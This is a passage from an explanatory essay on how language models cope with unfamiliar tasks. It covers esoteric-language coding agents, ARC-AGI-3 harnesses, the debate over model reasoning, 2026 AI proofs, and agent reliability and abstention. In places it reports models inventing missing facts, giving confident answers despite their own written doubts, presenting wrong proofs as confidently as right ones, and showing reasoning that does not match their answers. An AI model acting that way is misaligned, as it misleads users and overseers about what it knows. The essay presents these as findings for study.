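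Three months later, an overlapping team gave the same problems to agents and obtained very different results. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six agents on four of the five languages. Their average scores were 11.3% for Kimi K2.5, 24.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 32.5% for GPT-5.4 mini, 66.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 86.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 99.7% for GPT-5.4. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 appear in both studies, so their scores can be compared directly. For EsoLang-Bench, the table gives each model's best result across the five prompting methods.

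| Language | GPT-5.4, EsoLang-Bench | GPT-5.4, as an agent | Kimi K2.5, EsoLang-Bench | Kimi K2.5, as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

The models and problems were the same, but several other things had changed:

- In EsoLang-Bench, a model met each problem separately. An agent worked through all 80 in one session and could reuse earlier work.
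- An EsoLang-Bench model had one try or at most five rounds of revision. An agent could run its programs locally as often as it liked and then make up to three submissions.
- The agents had a file editor, a command line and a workspace that lasted for the whole session.
- The agents could write programs in other languages. The basic EsoLang-Bench prompt told the model to output nothing but code in the target language.
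- Both studies capped a reply at 32,000 tokens, but an agent could take many turns over one problem.
- After a failed attempt, an EsoLang-Bench model with interpreter feedback saw the expected output next to its own. An agent learned only how many of the six hidden tests its submission had passed.

The last difference favoured EsoLang-Bench, which makes the agents' lead more striking. All the others favoured the agents.

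On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly. Nothing in their instructions suggested this technique, which is called metaprogramming. Brainfuck has no named variables, so a programmer has to remember which memory cell holds which number and where the pointer is, and one misplaced symbol can break everything after it. A Python generator can name the cells and produce the same arithmetic correctly each time. On one problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program directly, and it failed. The agent then wrote a generator, which produced a 24,500-character program that passed all six tests.

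Sharma and colleagues tested how much generators written in Python mattered by forbidding them. On Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 29. Both models also did much worse on Befunge-98 under the ban. Python itself wasn't essential, because GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with generators in JavaScript and 79 with generators in Rust. Opus 4.6 solved 63 and 55.

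In EsoLang-Bench, GPT-5.4 solved at most 5 of the 80 Brainfuck problems. In the other study, it solved 29 as an agent that had to write Brainfuck directly, and 79 with generators. The tools, extra attempts and continuous session therefore seem to account for about 24 of the additional solutions, and the generators for another 50. This split is approximate because the prompts and software also differed, but it suggests that most of the improvement came from turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one.

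Sharma and colleagues limited agents to 3, 5, 15 or 30 local code runs per problem, or set no limit. Opus 4.6 improved with more runs, while Haiku 4.5 stayed near zero on both languages. Opus 4.6 also solved the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with roughly half the tokens that Sonnet 4.6 used. The weaker agents had the tools but could not turn the feedback into a working method.

Scores on familiar work did little to predict this. Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 78.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests agents on real problems from public Python projects, but they were 88 points apart on the esoteric languages. A deployer who looked only at SWE-Bench Verified would have considered all six agents nearly equal, although the gaps between best and worst were 33 and 44 points on two other mainstream benchmarks.

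Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the languages were absent from training, and all the languages have public documentation and working interpreters. The hospital's private query language also has an interpreter, but trial and error on a live booking system could cancel real appointments. An agent would need a test copy of the database to work as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did.

### Tasks without instructions

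The programming agents knew what their programs had to do and could read how the language worked. Some benchmarks also require the agent to work out the method, the rules or even the goal.

*AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, by Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach, reports results from BuilderBench, in which an agent controls a simulated robot arm and has to build a given structure from blocks. The agent receives the target position of each block but no building plan. Agents based on leading models of early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, solved many easy tasks, some with as many as nine blocks, but failed the hard ones.

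One of the hard tasks is to build a T shape from three cubes, with two side by side on top of the third. The cubes are 4 centimetres wide, so the centre of each upper cube lies exactly above an edge of the lower one, and the slightest push tips it off. Turning the bottom cube by 45 degrees solves this, because its corners then reach about 2.8 centimetres from its centre and support the centres of the upper cubes, which are 2 centimetres out. Opus 4.6 had three attempts and could carry notes from one to the next. In its notes, it correctly identified the instability, but it kept stacking the cubes the same way, on the chance that the two upper cubes would steady each other.

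In another task, the arm had to keep two cubes in mid-air, one above the other, which it could do by gripping both at once. Opus 4.6 instead planned to test for an invisible platform, although its first attempt had already shown the cubes resting on the ground. Ghugare and colleagues suggest that the agents' main weakness was a lack of exploration. The agents usually chose actions that seemed likely to finish the task immediately and rarely tried something just to learn from it. The researchers acknowledge that the agents may also have had trouble picturing the scene because they worked from lists of coordinates. The agents' success on easy structures is some evidence against this explanation, but those structures needed no unusual arrangement.

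ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration on a larger scale, using puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. At each step the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number people needed when they first played. An agent that completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline scores 100%. Some of the games are public, and the organisers hold back others for official scoring.

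When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best official score for a leading model was 0.51%. In July it was 7.78%, from GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026). By September, scores were close to the maximum, but they depended heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

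| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the three newer models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's December results. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from the ARC Prize leaderboard. It is probably an adapter score, because the leaderboard's figures for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra match their adapter scores.

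An agent that loses its reasoning between moves has to work out again what it had already understood. The effect is largest when the model thinks less at each step. At its medium reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% with the standard harness and 98.4% with the adapter. The adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $48,000 for the standard run. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same weakness in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history.

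The successful agents used much the same approach as the programmers with their generators. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned the games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking events. It needed fewer actions than the median person in the foundation's tests on 96% of levels. Zeng and colleagues built this approach into a harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything observed so far, and plan with it. The harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 95.4%. Part of that gain came from using a higher reasoning setting to rerun any game that scored below 80 and keeping the better result.

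Given these results, the BuilderBench diagnosis seems out of date for the strongest models. BuilderBench's agents, which failed to explore with blocks, came from the period when no leading model scored above 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The newest models explore unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people. However, it is unclear how unfamiliar the games now are. The held-back games are new to the models, but developers have had the public ones since March and could have trained models on many similar games. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from such training and how much is general.

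Smaller models remain far behind on ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 2.8%, Inkling 2 Small 2.6% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.8%. The same three models score between 61% and 82% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test made of static puzzles. As with the programming agents, a model can do well on one benchmark and very poorly on another. A better harness may close part of the gap. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran a compressed open-weight model on a single graphics card with no internet access. The agents tested their guesses about a game in short bursts of actions, then saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. The system scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition without any training on the test games. Frieder attributes the score to many separate design and training choices rather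 than any single one.

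## Whether failures on unfamiliar tasks show a lack of reasoning

Some researchers conclude from failures like those on the letter puzzles that language models do not really reason, even when they write out what looks like reasoning. The argument has three premises:

1. A model's accuracy falls as tasks become less familiar.
2. The unfamiliar task needs the same reasoning as the familiar one.
3. A system that solved the familiar task by reasoning would not do so much worse on the unfamiliar one.

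If all three hold, the model probably solved the familiar task by reproducing learned patterns. Zhao and colleagues conclude that apparent reasoning "can be a mirage" that comes from memorising training examples or interpolating between them. They also argue that the success of this apparent reasoning depends on the distance between training and test tasks rather than on a model's design or size.

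### How models fail

A lower score on an unfamiliar task is weak evidence by itself that a model can't reason, since a harder task would lower anyone's score. The kinds of mistakes models make are better evidence for the sceptics' view. In DataAlchemy, for example, models sometimes gave answers that didn't match their working, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign of pattern-matching.

The mistakes are fairly orderly. A model asked for "M, then M" that carries out M and then R has done both operations correctly, but for a different question. This supports the claim that models choose a procedure by its resemblance to training examples, but it doesn't show that they can't follow a procedure once they have chosen it. Zhao and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers corrupted or removed steps in a model's written reasoning. The final answer often stayed the same, which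 suggests that the written steps did not produce it.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made the best-known version of the argument in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They gave reasoning models puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, with a third peg as a spare, and may never place a larger disc on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be left with whom. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero.

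Running out of tokens did not seem to explain the collapse, because near that puzzle size the models began to write less reasoning even though they had tokens left. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. One model could solve a five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but not a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. This difference is hard to explain if the number of steps is what makes a puzzle difficult. The Apple team suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare online, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

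### Falls that shrink

Some of the drops in performance that support the first premise have since shrunk or disappeared. For example, GPT-5.4 went from solving almost none of the Brainfuck problems to solving almost all of them once it had tools. Both studies tested the same model, so later training on the task can't explain this gain, though it might explain others. The low score reflected the test conditions as well as the model's training.

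Extra training is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gains on ARC-AGI-3. Weaker agents also still did badly on the unfamiliar programming languages, even with the same tools. The first premise therefore still holds for many models and conditions, but a drop in performance measured on one model without tools may not predict how well another model will do with tools.

The claim that size matters little rests on models with at most 14 billion weights. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how far a test task lies from the training data of large commercial models. In their repair experiment, a tiny share of new examples was enough to teach the models an unseen combination of operations. This could mean that the models had lacked the right pattern to copy, or that they had already learned most of what they needed. A model with no usable grasp of the separate operations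 would presumably have needed more examples.

### Puzzles that become harder as well as less familiar

The second premise fails if the new version of a task is harder for reasons other than unfamiliarity. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player moves n discs by moving the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moving the largest disc, and then moving the n − 1 discs on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The procedure stays the same as discs are added, but the number of moves to track grows exponentially.

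Suppose a model knows the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle but makes a mistake on one move in a thousand, independently each time. It would complete seven discs (127 moves) without error 88% of the time, ten discs (1,023 moves) 36% of the time, and twelve discs (4,095 moves) less than 2% of the time. A graph of these results would look like a sudden collapse in reasoning, even though the model's error rate per move stayed the same.

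Lawsen (2025) made several objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. The test required a full list of moves, and for the largest towers that list is longer than a model can output. The models also scored zero for failing to solve some River Crossing puzzles that were impossible, because six or more pairs cannot cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that would print the moves for 15 discs, and they succeeded.

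These objections explain only some of the failures. At roughly ten tokens per move, a ten-disc solution needs about 10,000 tokens, well below the 64,000 the Apple team allowed. Writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model could reproduce one from memory. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, and when they included only solvable River Crossing puzzles, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still failed at around eight discs, even when they could give their moves in stages. Eight discs take only 255 moves, so those models must have made mistakes much more often than once in a thousand moves, or failed in some other way.

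The models' collapse on River Crossing was therefore partly due to an error in the test, but their failures on the Tower of Hanoi showed a real weakness in carrying out long procedures. All the experiments used models from 2025, and none cleanly separates the effect of a task's unfamiliarity from the effect of its length.

### How people do on unfamiliar versions

The third premise needs a comparison with people, who can certainly reason. In a classic test, each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants decide which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other". Griggs and Cox (1982) found that almost no students solved a version like this, but about three quarters solved a version with the same logical form in which the cards showed drinks and ages and the rule was a minimum drinking age. A large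 drop in performance on unfamiliar material is therefore compatible with being able to reason.

However, people's accuracy does not always drop as much as models' does. *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) tested people and GPT models on problems such as "if abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become?" It then shuffled the alphabet, so that a different letter came next. People continued to do well, while the GPT models' accuracy dropped sharply. Supporting the third premise requires results of this kind, in which people and models face the same change.

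Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from Counterfactual Tasks Supports Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that the shuffled problems require counting positions in an alphabet, which language models do badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it could solve the shuffled problems too. If the code only did the counting, then counting was probably the obstacle. GPT-4 still had to work out the analogy and express it as a program, although a sceptic could object that the code turned the problem into a familiar programming task. A person with a pencil might also write out the new alphabet and number the letters.

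Few tests of altered problems include people, and how well people would do is easy to overestimate. When OpenAI introduced the school mathematics problems that *GSM-Symbolic* later altered, a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on the original versions.

### The mathematics of 2026

In late 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that experts had been unable to solve for decades. On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of results from an internal model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI sorted the papers into 372 groups and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent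 (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026), so experts did not guide the model while it produced them.

In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. About a fifth of the results are counterexamples, and most of the others prove general statements. For 42% of the problems, the release includes a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

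The most famous result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the zeros except some well-understood ones have a real part of 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded a strip of any fixed width. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for this result, so the three-hour average is a poor guide to the resources it required.

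On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (ABC News, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026). But he had guided it for months, so the October results are better evidence of what a model can do by itself.

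Earlier in the year, an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reported that the attempt still raised the share of zeros proven to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Even this partial result took a failed first run and then a day and a half of work with about 60 subagents, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

These proofs directly address one of the sceptics' charges. Zhao and colleagues describe models that write fluent but logically inconsistent steps, and an inconsistent step would make a Lean proof fail. The proofs show that a model, a checker and sometimes a mathematician can together produce a very long valid argument. But the finished file leaves out whatever the system tried and dropped, so it doesn't reveal how often the model's next step is valid.

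A valid Lean proof does not show that the written explanation accompanying it is correct, either. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a study of OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow. The study found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. In DataAlchemy, too, the reasoning shown did not match the result.

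### In what sense the proofs were new

The complete proofs cannot have been in the training data, but many of the results and methods they use were already published. The Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites. Rubinstein's working guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), includes a census of the published results the proof uses. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's paper on the weaker 7/8 result includes a new sieve (a tool for estimating how many numbers survive certain exclusions), but presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In *A Discovery by Accident?*, the commentator vzocca writes that another AI result from 2026, a disproof, used only known techniques in a new combination.

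The models had also had a great deal of practice at this type of task, since post-training includes mathematics with checkable answers. The proofs combine mostly familiar parts in new ways, so they are weaker evidence about tasks whose parts are missing from training, such as writing bookings in the hospital's private query language.

If combining known parts is still interpolation, as a sceptic could say, then so is a good deal of human mathematics, which makes the sceptical conclusion much weaker. Another October result illustrates this. OpenAI's model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reports that Andrew Granville and other number theorists had tried to prove this for decades. Within weeks, mathematicians working with AI had simplified the argument, and Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, shortened it to three pages, using more elementary,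 classical methods.

If interpolation includes finding an argument like that, then interpolation can solve problems that experts could not, and calling a model an interpolator gives little reason to expect it to fail on a new problem. If interpolation means staying close to particular worked examples, as the small models in DataAlchemy did, the proofs are strong evidence that the best models can do more than interpolate in this sense. The Landau–Siegel case is also evidence against the third premise. Experts who could certainly reason missed a short argument for decades, so failing to find a solution is poor evidence that a person or model cannot reason.

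### Solving one problem and solving the next

The proofs show that models can solve some new problems, but not that a model will usually solve the next one. OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a rate of about 9%, or about 6% if only full solutions count. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, according to Leech and colleagues. These results are extraordinary for problems that experts had left open, but a deployer could not use an assistant that succeeded at this rate.

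The number of attempts matters as much as the number of successes. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems and put the cost of each at under $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. Ten solutions would be much weaker evidence of reasoning if the company had attempted a thousand problems than if it had attempted only ten.

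The First Proof test shows how models perform when people see every answer. Early in 2026, mathematicians set ten research problems whose solutions they had never published, so a model could not have copied them. Public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable. The Stack reported that an unreleased OpenAI model may have solved five, though OpenAI's researchers had prompted it along the way and had not kept clear records. These models are older than the ones behind the autumn's results, but they presented their wrong proofs as confidently as their right ones. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness was hard to establish without experts.

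A reliable checker makes a low success rate much less of a problem. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Twenty attempts have an 88% chance of including at least one correct proof, which a proof checker such as Lean can identify. Without a checker, a user who receives one attempt has a 10% chance of getting a correct proof and may not be able to tell whether it is correct.

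Most deployed answers are closer to the second case. If a patient asks the hospital's assistant whether to fast before a blood test, the assistant sends one reply, and no program can confirm that it is right. Bookings are only partly checkable, because the database will reject a query with a syntax error but accept a well-formed one that cancels the wrong patient's appointment.

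## Reliability as distinct from capability

A hospital evaluating its booking assistant will probably start with average accuracy, the share of test requests the assistant handles correctly. Accuracy measures capability. Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system gives acceptable results under the conditions of its use. Two assistants with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. If one fails only when a parent books for a child, the hospital can send those parents to a clerk. If the other fails just as often but on all kinds of bookings and without warning, a clerk has to check every booking.

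### The parts of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measures these with twelve metrics. It takes this scheme from aviation, nuclear power and car safety.

*Consistency* means getting the same result on repeated runs. Suppose two patients in the same position ask for a refund of a missed-appointment fee, and the assistant grants one and denies the other. Average accuracy includes one success and one failure but doesn't show that the cases were identical. To measure consistency, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times. If a share p of the runs succeeds, the task scores (2p − 1)², which is 0 when half the runs succeed and 1 when every run has the same outcome, even if they all fail.

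*Robustness* means that performance stays stable when something that should not matter changes, such as wording. An assistant might handle 95% of test messages written by one engineer, then fail when a patient writes "can't make Tuesday, take me off the list" instead of "cancel my appointment". The metric is accuracy on reworded requests divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1.

*Predictability* depends on how well the assistant's confidence matches its results. If it is well calibrated, about 80% of the bookings it reports with 80% confidence are right. To measure calibration, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. An assistant that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every booking is perfectly calibrated, but a clerk still can't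 tell which bookings to check. For that, the assistant also needs discrimination, which means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The AUC measures discrimination. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

*Abstention* means using that confidence to decide when not to act. An assistant that hands doubtful bookings to a clerk may complete slightly fewer bookings than one that attempts them all, but make far fewer wrong ones.

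*Limited harm*, which Rabanser and colleagues call safety, concerns how much harm the assistant causes when it fails. Two assistants may each fail on 5% of requests, but when they fail, one leaves the appointment unchanged and the other cancels somebody else's. Rabanser and colleagues describe a real case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy ruled this out, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

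### Repeated runs

If each run succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that eight runs all succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. That is too low for a hospital that needs the assistant to work every time, but the failures would matter little to a user who could check each answer and retry.

Runs of the same request are rarely independent, because they share a model, a prompt and a level of difficulty. Suppose an assistant always succeeds on 90% of requests and always fails on the rest. Its average success rate is 90%, and the probability that all eight runs of a randomly chosen request succeed is also 90%, compared with 43% if the runs were independent. Retrying doesn't help, since the probability of at least one success is still 90%. In a milder case, half the requests always succeed and the other half succeed 80% of the time. All eight runs then succeed with probability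 (1 + 0.8⁸) / 2, or about 58%.

If repeated runs of a request are independent, the chance that all eight succeed is p⁸, where p is the success rate on that request. The overall rate is the average of p⁸ over requests. The curve p⁸ bends upwards, so even when p varies between requests, this average can't be lower than the eighth power of the average p, which is 43% when the average p is 90%. A hospital that knows only the 90% can't tell where its overall rate falls between 43% and 90%, and has to run the same requests repeatedly to find out.

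The consistency score separates these assistants, though not perfectly. Over five runs per request, the assistant that always gets the same result on a given request scores 1, and the one with a 90% chance of success on every request averages about 0.71. An assistant with a 50% chance would average 0.2 rather than 0, because five runs can't split evenly.

### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 open-ended tasks that involve web searches and files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds, so it resembles the hospital's case. The researchers kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors. They ran each task five times, reworded it five ways, made tools fail with a probability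 of 20% and changed data formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

One study found that accuracy climbed steadily over 24 months while overall reliability improved only a little. Most models handled tool failures and format changes well, but some lost accuracy when the instructions were reworded. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run, but in a different order. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to solve a task.

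Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* show that the parts improved unevenly between the two OpenAI models.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration (1 is perfect) | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.57 | 0.72 |
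| Share of tasks with no rule broken | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The average calibration gap for this pair shrank from 0.27 to 0.11, which is more than "only a little." But consistency and compliance with the rules hardly improved. Across all the models, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Progress was also weaker on open-ended work. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

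The tracker also corrects an error in the preprint's consistency formula, which scored a task as zero unless all its runs had the same result. The 30% to 75% range in *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, is therefore out of date.

Discrimination matters most for abstention, but on τ-bench most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying the tasks they had got right. Rabanser and colleagues credit only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 with a modest ability to do this, although GPT-5.5, which scored 0.72, seems to have had some too. On GAIA, most models did modestly better than chance, but newer models were no better than older ones, and some were worse. The agents rated their confidence only after finishing a task, so even an accurate rating would have come too late to prevent a wrong cancellation.

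A model that is always right is also consistent and has nothing to be overconfident about, so improving accuracy could eventually make a model reliable too. Rabanser and colleagues accept this in the limit, but they put the accuracy needed for unsupervised high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999%. At 99.9%, an assistant that handles 200 bookings a day would get one wrong every five days. They acknowledge that reliability would reach 100% in about three years if the current trend continued linearly, but they doubt it will, because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the last. Their tests predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5, so they can't show whether the gap has since narrowed.

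### Trading coverage for accuracy

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer goes back to work by Chow in 1970, according to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026). The deployer picks a confidence threshold, the system answers when its confidence is above that threshold, and a person handles the rest. Coverage is the share of requests the system answers. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 familiar requests to the hospital's assistant and 1,000 that arrive after a distribution shift, such as the opening of a clinic with unusual booking rules.

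| Answer only if confidence is at least | Familiar: coverage | Familiar: accuracy | After shift: coverage | After shift: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (answer everything) | 100% | 86.0% | 100% | 66.0% |
| 60% | 90% | 91.1% | 85% | 72.4% |
| 80% | 75% | 95.3% | 65% | 79.2% |
| 95% | 50% | 98.0% | 40% | 85.0% |

If the hospital will tolerate errors in at most 5% of the answers it sends, it would choose the 80% threshold on the familiar data. After the shift, about 21% of the answers sent at that threshold contain errors, and no threshold in the table meets the 5% target. Coverage drops only from 75% to 65%, so a manager watching the number of handovers might not notice the problem. Accuracy still rises with each threshold, so confidence remains useful for ranking answers, but the same confidence level now corresponds to lower accuracy.

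*Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) used small models to pick out names in financial text. On familiar text, answering only the 40% of sentences with the highest model confidence cut the share with errors from 34.3% to below 2%. On moderately different text, abstaining cut the share from 58.8% to roughly 15–25%, but only when the models answered a small fraction of the sentences. On very different text, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no confidence signal identified a usefully large set of correct answers.

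A threshold can also become too strict when it is applied to a different test. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), one model answered 69.5% of the questions in a science test with a threshold set on that test, but 28.8% with a threshold carried over from another multiple-choice test. Two other models answered nothing with the carried-over threshold. Errors stayed low because the models left most or all of the questions unanswered.

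Statistical guarantees can also fail under shift, because they usually assume that new data resemble the data used to set the threshold. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested a standard method on two models in nine shifted settings with a target error rate of 10%, and the actual rates were 24.5% and 12.1%. Shift is only part of the reason, because the method guarantees how often a set of candidate answers includes the right one, not the error rate among the questions the model answers rather than declines.

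Thresholds do sometimes work on data other than the data they were set on. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set them on one benchmark of long factual answers and applied them to another, where error rates stayed broadly in line with the targets. The two benchmarks pose much the same task, which probably helped.

Better confidence estimates also help. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that when the language of the questions changed, a method based on agreement between answers had an average calibration error of 0.08, versus 0.14 for the model's token probabilities. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence on mathematics problems and found that calibration also improved on science and trivia questions, though gaps between confidence and accuracy remained.

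### Questions nobody could answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models recognise questions that have no definite answer. Its 20 data sets contain more than 35,000 such questions. Some have false premises or missing details, and others concern events after the model's training. One example asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. The researchers made some of the questions by deleting the facts from mathematics and science problems. Another language model judged whether each reply abstained, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

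The 20 models were good at abstaining when nobody knows the answer, but struggled to abstain on other kinds of questions they should not have answered. Llama models with 405 billion parameters abstained hardly any better than those with 8 billion. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, and often invented the missing facts. They frequently expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. A system prompt describing when not to answer improved abstention without causing many needless abstentions.

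Those models, which include GPT-4o and o1, are now old, but the effect of reasoning training has persisted. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their non-reasoning counterparts and found that the reasoning models had more trouble abstaining. They also wrote at least as much reasoning on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

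Unanswerable questions differ from unfamiliar ones. The question about the dog is unanswerable because it lacks a number, though it is otherwise ordinary. A booking in the hospital's private query language is unfamiliar but has a right answer, which the model may be unable to produce. Of the six kinds of question in AbstentionBench, only those about recent events directly test whether a model recognises the limits of its training. The results are still relevant, because a model that answers despite its own written doubts could do the same on unfamiliar work. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models registered internally that a problem was unsolvable but failed to abstain.

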